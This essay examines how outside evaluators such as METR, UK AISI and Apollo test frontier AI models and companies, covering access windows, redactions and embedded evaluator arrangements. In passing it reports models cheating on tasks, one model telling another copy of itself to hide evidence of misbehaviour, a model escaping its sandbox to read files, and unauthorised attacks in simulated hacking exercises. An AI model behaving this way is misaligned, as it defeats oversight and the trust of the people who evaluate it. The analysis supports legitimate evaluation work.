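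To make progress, evaluators have to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks. METR also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might help. Both remedies take time, so a longer window helps if evaluators use it to make these changes. However, a capable model may then find another loophole.

The effect of cheating on METR's estimates had grown quickly. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, counting cheating as success and removing some faulty tasks roughly doubled the estimate. For GPT-5.6 Sol seven months later, the estimate varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR counted cheating.

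METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. On that basis, it did not believe the model could fully automate AI research. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends heavily on figures from OpenAI, the model's developer.

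OpenAI also told METR about incidents from its internal use of the model, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, since the same monitoring would probably catch something worse. It would be more worried if a later model appeared to misbehave much less, because it might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR thinks a traditional test before release can't rule this out, because doing so takes deep access to the company's internal systems.

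### Ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. METR had access to each for 10 business days, half the European benchmark of 20. If access ended no later than the day before each release, it began by 18 August for Mythos 5.1 and by 8 September for Opus 5.5.

METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten days, but it based its assessment primarily on what Anthropic told it and on its own knowledge of earlier models, with a few tests to complement them (METR, 2026). Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire about the model's capabilities and factors relevant to controlling it, and let METR interview a member of the team that tracks AI research capabilities. Another source, which METR could not disclose, made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities.

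With access to the model's visible reasoning, METR ran three tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget NanoGPT Speedrun | Speed up the training of a small language model under tight limits | Markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 |
| Sunlight | Carry out open-ended research and write a report | Below expert level |
| Language Model Conceptual Argumentation | Reason about conceptual arguments | Below expert level |

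Across the tests, Mythos 5.1 did best on tasks where it could measure its progress and try again, and less well where it had to judge what was worth doing. The Anthropic researcher METR interviewed had the same impression. METR thinks much real AI research is like the second kind of task, because experiments are expensive and feedback is sparse. It therefore concluded that the model would noticeably speed up researchers but probably could not run a frontier project lasting several weeks by itself.

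Interviewing people who have worked with a model for weeks is an easy way to learn about its judgement, because they have seen it choose between many approaches, while an evaluator with ten days may see a few dozen such choices. In Anthropic's own assessment, the most important evidence is likewise its staff's extensive use of Mythos 5.1 before the release. Anthropic acknowledges that its evidence on alignment is somewhat weaker than it was for Mythos 5, because staff had used Mythos 5.1 less.

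METR could not observe the work itself, which weakens this kind of evidence. Staff can also overestimate how much a model helps them. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about an earlier model, Mythos Preview, they reported a roughly fourfold gain in productivity, which METR suspects was too high. Anthropic itself estimated that the effect on overall progress was less than twofold.

Anthropic's executive summary makes METR's findings look more clear-cut than they were. It describes the model's ability to accelerate research as in line with current trends and METR's findings as consistent with that assessment. METR agreed that the model was unlikely to automate research fully. But it wrote that the NanoGPT result was consistent with an "above-trend increase in specific capabilities" relevant to AI research, though it thought Anthropic might have trained its models on similar tasks.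 METR added that it had not aimed to verify whether the model stayed below any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

METR (2026) ran five tasks on Opus 5.5, including the NanoGPT and argumentation tests. It asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. The second question is about the company's past, so an evaluator can't answer it by testing a model, however long the access window. Answering it requires internal records, and Anthropic says that even its own indicators lag, so a very recent acceleration would be hard to detect with them.

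METR called this work preliminary too, and did not attempt to assess whether Opus 5.5 had particular alignment properties. That limit is easy to miss in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), which names METR and Frontier Design as external evaluators and in the next sentence reports the model's excellent results in Anthropic's own alignment test. Anthropic is more specific in the system card, where it links the external testing to its conclusion that the model remained far from replacing its researchers.

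### Mythos 5.2: 47 days before the release

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). That day, METR (2026) published observations from 23 September, 47 days earlier. If Anthropic received them promptly, it had 32 weekdays to act on them. OpenAI had three full working days between METR's interim report on GPT-5 and GPT-5's release.

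Anthropic made this lead time possible by having METR test an older checkpoint. METR elsewhere calls this checkpoint "Model 3 Early", but its published conclusions use the name of the finished model. METR found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a program can check, based mainly on the NanoGPT test, the questionnaire and another interview with a researcher. It thought full automation of AI research was unlikely but was uncertain.

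The first conclusion should be more likely than the second to hold for the finished model. If an early snapshot is already much stronger than its predecessor, the finished model probably is too. But seven more weeks of development could add abilities the snapshot lacked, so a finding that something is "unlikely" becomes less reliable with every change to the model.

UK AISI had seen such a change in the spring, when it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on two simulated networks that a model has to break into, and then a newer checkpoint about a month after the model's launch. The newer checkpoint solved the harder simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. According to The Decoder, no model had solved it before, including the earlier version of Mythos. Assuming the earlier version also had ten attempts,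 it would have failed all of them only about 3% of the time if its true success rate had been 30%. The difference is therefore unlikely to be luck, though a larger computing budget could also have contributed.

Anthropic could keep most of the lead time and reduce the uncertainty by having METR repeat the NanoGPT test on the final version. The test produces a measurable result, and METR would already have its tools working. If the score barely changed, readers could apply the September conclusions to the released model with more confidence. If it rose sharply, Anthropic would need a new assessment.

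METR also refers readers to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) for an update to its September view. It had much more internal information for that assessment.

METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from the day after the release of Opus 5.5, so its work on the two models probably overlapped. A count of staff hours, like SecureBio's 22, would show how much work METR did on each.

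### Who could change the text

OpenAI and Anthropic each had a say in what METR published, but in different ways. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review was for confidential material, and METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone. OpenAI still had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It had the same right with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

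For Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Anthropic printed that text in its system card, and METR then posted it on its own site. Anthropic could change the wording itself, rather than only approve or reject it, but METR's sign-off means that it accepted every sentence published in its name.

With a right of approval, a conclusion might never appear, while with joint editing it might appear in softer words that the evaluator can accept. Readers can't detect either from the finished text, so a note on what changed, like the list of redactions that Sato gave for GPT-5, would be useful in both cases. The footnote about METR's undisclosed source for Mythos 5.1 partly serves this purpose, because readers learn from it that some evidence is missing and which conclusion that evidence supported.

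METR does this work unpaid, so money is a smaller concern. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access to their models and free tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering, so it would lose something if a company ended the relationship.

The evaluators' accounts of four of the tests, together with Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, give these answers to the seven questions:

| Item | GPT-5.5 (SecureBio) | Mythos 5 (METR) | GPT-5.6 Sol (METR) | Mythos 5.1 (METR) |
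|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and unit of time | 2 to 9 April | Not given | Not given | 10 business days, no dates |
| Active testing time | About 22 hours of expert questioning; automated tests not timed | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Checkpoint tested | Two pre-release checkpoints, no labels | Not given | Final checkpoint and "railfree" version | Not given by METR; the card's default is the final snapshot |
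| Depth of access | Biological filter off, refusals intact | API access and a little information | Raw chain of thought and questionnaire answers | Visible reasoning, 212 scores, questionnaire, interview |
| Limited or refused | No list; refusals hampered one test | No list; only "a small amount" of extra information | No list | No list; one source not disclosed |
| Lead time | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
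| Who could edit | Not given | Not given | OpenAI had to approve | Anthropic could edit, METR signed off |

Anthropic writes in the Mythos 5.1 card that results come from the final snapshot "unless otherwise specified", but this is weak evidence that METR had that snapshot. Anthropic also writes that it gives external evaluators different versions of a model, for example with and without harmlessness training. METR's access probably began at least two weeks before the release, and Anthropic would have had to finish the model by then for METR to start with the final snapshot.

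### Outside tests in the newest system cards

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September 2026, has two sections on UK AISI's work, one about alignment and one about monitorability (how well a supervisor can spot misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning). It also has a section, less than a page long, on Apollo Research's work. In the card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI separates the evaluations behind its decisions on hacking and AI self-improvement from "additional informational assessments". The same labels would be useful for outside tests, because only tests that inform a decision need lead time.

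Mowshowitz (2026) reports in his review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 likewise has separate sections on METR and UK AISI. He accepts most of Anthropic's risk decisions but objects to its conclusion that the model stays below the threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. METR's September view that full automation was unlikely bears mainly on the first condition.

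Anthropic does state a time limit for one of its biology exercises, in a passage of the card quoted by Mowshowitz. Expert teams had 16 hours to complete a task with Mythos 5.2's help, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without the model would have taken 15 working days. The teams also reported significant trouble with the products and tools they used. They had little chance to fix such faults in 16 hours, so the exercise may understate what the model could contribute.

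Outside testers can also find problems they weren't looking for. Anthropic reports that an external partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and did not name the partner in its summary.

UK AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra is the clearest recent case of an outside result that contrasts with the developer's. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test based on the Hugging Face breach. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it attacks something outside its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. UK AISI tested Astra before its public release in simulated hacking exercises, with the filters against cyberattacks turned off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs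 unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

Both results can be true. The scenarios differed, and OpenAI may have tested a later checkpoint or left some safeguards on for Astra. Training aimed at one kind of scenario may also have failed to carry over to the other. Somebody would have to run both tests on the same version with the same safeguards to find out why the results differed. Knowing how many days each team had would not help much. UK AISI published its findings on 28 September, 25 days after the date on OpenAI's card, with a technical report that lets other researchers examine the set-up.

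## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, like nearly all the tests described so far, took place in the run-up to a public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that testing at this stage is too late for some serious dangers. It compares the practice with crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices. Those products mainly endanger the people who use them, so it is enough to finish testing before the first sale. An AI model can harm people who never use it, even while it is still inside the company.

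METR's list of such dangers includes theft of the weights and sabotage of research, which it raised again when it tested GPT-5. The list also includes misuse by an employee, and a model copying itself to outside computers or winning over human supporters, possibly while the company is still training it.

In a hypothetical timetable, staff start using a model on 1 May, an outside evaluator receives it on 10 June, and the company releases it on 8 July. The evaluator has four weeks, which meets the European benchmark of 20 business days, but staff have already used the model for 40 days when the evaluator runs the first test.

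METR added that training a model is harder to undo than releasing it. A company can end public misuse by withdrawing the model, but as long as it stores the weights, somebody can steal them. METR still considered tests before release necessary. It wanted companies to at least test a model for dangerous abilities before staff use it widely, and to protect whistleblowers better. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 confirmed its concern.

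### Four companies in February and March 2026

METR first tried an alternative with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses companies rather than single models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a release was near.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, with the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR used this material, its own tests and public sources to judge whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. It expected that to change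 substantially within months.

METR gives the assessment window as 16 February to 16 March. Including both end dates, that is 29 calendar days, or 20 business days after excluding weekends and the US public holiday on 16 February. This matches the European benchmark, probably by coincidence. METR's dates mark the period that its conclusions describe, so a reader can't infer from them that METR spent 20 days with each company's model.

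METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report only after these approvals. The companies had no right to approve the public text, and METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements. METR sent them a draft as notice one week before the planned publication date and made minor edits in response to their comments.

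METR acknowledges making concessions to get this far, including letting a company leave the exercise silently, for any reason, until the company had approved the release of its information. If, hypothetically, five companies had joined and the one with the weakest safeguards had left, the public would have received a report on the other four, and the industry would have looked safer than it was. By contrast, when Apollo declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed this, so readers knew that an assessment was missing.

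The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it calls that judgement subjective. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but under these terms readers can't learn from the report which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards.

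### METR's terms at Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full.

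Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announces that the company has started to give METR this access. Anthropic argues it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and give the public their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face.

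*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team. The six also have company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices.

Amodei's word "ongoing" sets no end date and no minimum duration. Having no end date suits work that isn't tied to a release. Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's position at any time, so "ongoing" means the arrangement lasts only as long as both sides agree.

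The new terms give METR much more freedom to publish. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions about risk. Five days after the announcement, METR was still publishing work under the older, much stricter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have blocked their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report of August and expected different terms in future.

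Anthropic kept the right to require the removal of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's assessment of 5 November describes this right more broadly, saying Anthropic could redact "any non-public information". In return, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR had set out this approach to transparency on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement.

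| METR's work | Could a company stop publication? | What could it redact? | What did METR tell readers about redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | No, but it could leave silently beforehand | Non-public information about itself | Only those METR thought highly relevant |
| Review of 20 October | Yes | Any part | That there were none |
| Assessment of 5 November | METR freely shared its main conclusions | Any non-public information | That they covered most of the best evidence, with a table of what was missing |

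### The assessment of 5 November

METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is 57 weekdays, almost three times the European benchmark. The effort equalled about two and a half full-time people, or some 140 working days for one person, compared with ten for FAR.AI's 80 hours with GPT-5. Six people had access by October, so the number of people with access is a poor guide to the amount of work.

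METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. More than three quarters of the assessment period fell before the 15 October announcement, so only part of the assessment could count as a trial of employee-like access.

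METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measurement behind this is an index that combines many benchmark scores:

| Calculation | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
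| Range under other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration.

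AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before. METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its main conclusions, which limits how far readers can trace its reasoning. Anthropic said it did this to keep out confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

That is a serious reason for withholding information. If a company has found ways to speed up AI research, publishing them would help its rivals do the same, and Anthropic had been calling on the industry to slow down. But an assessment of how fast the company itself is moving depends largely on details of its computing power and methods, so the same reason covers nearly everything of interest. In a test of a model's knowledge of viruses, by contrast, the developer can remove a few dangerous details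 and still publish the method and the score.

More time would not have let readers check the redacted evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR's full evidence makes a conclusion 90% likely and that the published part alone would make it 60% likely. Readers have to trust METR for the difference. If another month of work raised METR's confidence to 95% but Anthropic redacted all the new evidence, the published part would still support only 60%.

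The redactions also matter more here than in an ordinary model test, because outsiders cannot repeat the 15 interviews at Anthropic or reopen its internal records. In an ordinary test, other researchers can repeat much of the work and look for mistakes once the developer has released the model.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is more useful than only saying that some material is missing, because readers can see which conclusions depend on hidden evidence and adjust their trust in them. METR says the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that was important to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. This makes the redactions a greater loss,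 because other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's main findings but regrets the redactions. His summary notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further, which is the finding readers would most want to check.

### What the private version contained

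The public and private versions of a text can differ greatly even when both are accurate. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate slightly under two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the overall factor exceeded two.

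METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". I think METR is right, because a speed-up of 1.2 is also less than two, and readers of the public report could not have known how close Anthropic was to the threshold of two.

METR published a separate review of that part of the risk report on the same day as its assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but says those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. Because this second conclusion concerns the company's own progress, an evaluator with two weeks of access to a model could hardly have reached it, and METR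 did so by reading documents that outsiders don't normally see.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered Anthropic's pledge on 12 September by promising that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of embedded assessments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement and Apollo's account of its terms.

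Apollo is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether the safeguards would detect this. OpenAI divides the question into four claims for Apollo to assess: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developer, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage, Apollo gets access to selected models, both released and unreleased, along with training checkpoints and data, records of changes made during training, and conversations with the researchers involved.

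If all six worked full-time, the project would take 24 person-months, almost four times METR's effort at Anthropic. METR's example suggests they may not work full-time, so the final reports should state how many hours they worked.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training rewarded and the other on tests, internal use and detectability. Both will list questions that Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

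Unlike the arrangements described so far, Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI bars it from publishing what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. In a hypothetical case, an engineer mentions that a training run rewarded a model for hiding its errors. If Apollo can confirm this from the training records, it can publish it, subject to redaction. Otherwise, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's information.

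The rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of a report, and a formal attestation is harder to retract than an informal remark. But an employee's account matters most when the records are incomplete, and in that case OpenAI decides whether the public hears it.

The other agreements differ in purpose. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It can sample checkpoints from the run and set its own priorities within the agreed access. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second project, on monitoring. Transluce will focus on a different area.

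Goodfire studies the internals of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work more than outside evaluation. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Readers of an evaluation should know about such an offer, even if no deal followed.

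Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues the programme falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", chosen to suit each assessment. An employee on the risk team doesn't have to agree in advance on which training run to look at. Former OpenAI safety researchers and others have also objected to the conditions.

OpenAI says the programme fulfils a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Signatories, including Anthropic, promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may well be meeting that commitment, but he objects that its announcement doesn't mention Altman's stronger one. The omission looks to him like a retreat, though he hopes the first phase will lead to fuller access.

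### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI signed these agreements five weeks after a dispute about contact with an outside evaluator. On 9 October, it announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

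The three reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information METR received and what the rules allowed. The dispute matters either way, because embedded evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look. Employees who are unsure what they may discuss will probably say less. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty by publishing its rules on what staff may tell Apollo and METR.

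### The seven disclosure items for work inside a company

The first column below draws on METR's executive summary, the second on its November assessment and the accounts of it by Bot Mutiny and Lorica, and the third on the announcements Mowshowitz quotes.

| Item | Frontier Risk Report | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and unit of time | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Four months; agreement signed 16 November |
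| Active testing time | Not given | About 2.5 full-time staff over 11 weeks | Team of six; hours not given |
| Checkpoint tested | Most capable internal models at the time | Data on released and unreleased models | Selected models and training checkpoints |
| Depth of access | Raw chain of thought, non-public information | Internal data, about 15 interviews | Training data and records, monitoring systems, staff |
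| Limited or refused | Only the most relevant redactions noted | No unrestricted access to systems or unreleased models | Limits on using staff conversations |
| Lead time | Not tied to a release | Not tied to a release; published a week after the work ended | Not given |
| Who could edit or redact | Companies approved the use of their information | Anthropic could redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redactions |

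Lead time needs a new definition when no release is involved. The useful figure would be the time between the evaluator's findings and the company's next important decision, such as starting a larger training run or giving staff a new model.

### Is access evidence?

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (September 2026) states the main objection to all these programmes in its title. The article discusses the companies' promises to open their operations to evaluators and how to ensure that the results are useful. An evaluator can spend months inside a company and learn little because it has no method that would reveal a problem, or learn a great deal and be unable to show it. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, similarly says in the EconoTimes article that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

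There are few reliable methods for assessing dangers such as a model escaping human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature. Financial auditors check structured claims against settled rules, but AI companies don't make such claims about safety, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on it. Cotra considers outside checks valuable, but she thinks the evidence has to be public for the field to develop standards. If an evaluator reaches the right answer through private judgement, others can't learn from the method or correct it.

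METR accepts part of this criticism. It wrote of its spring pilot that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* starts from the questions about internal AI development on which the public needs more evidence, and proposes how companies could work with METR to produce and share that evidence. One proposal is to study a company's internal incidents and ask whether training may be hiding signs of worse misalignment. This is a partial step towards a method that other evaluators could repeat. Evaluators also respond to the criticism by describing their own limits, as METR does in its table of redactions and as Apollo has promised to do in its reports.

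Gyges doubts that METR can check Anthropic at all. He argues that METR has too few staff, has no authority of its own, and is too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges suggests that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also objects to Amodei's comparison with supervisors in banks, because a government regulator has powers that METR lacks.

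He wrote this in September, and METR's two publications of 5 November are evidence against the broadest form of his claim. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic, its host, about the early-warning threshold, criticised the wording of Anthropic's report and told readers that the company had removed most of the best evidence. His point about authority still holds, because METR could not make Anthropic publish that evidence or change its plans.

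A second evaluator could make up for some of the missing evidence. Anthropic could let another organisation, with different staff and no social ties to the company, read the unredacted material and publish only whether it agreed with METR's conclusions. Competitors would learn almost nothing from this, and readers would no longer have to rely on one group's judgement.
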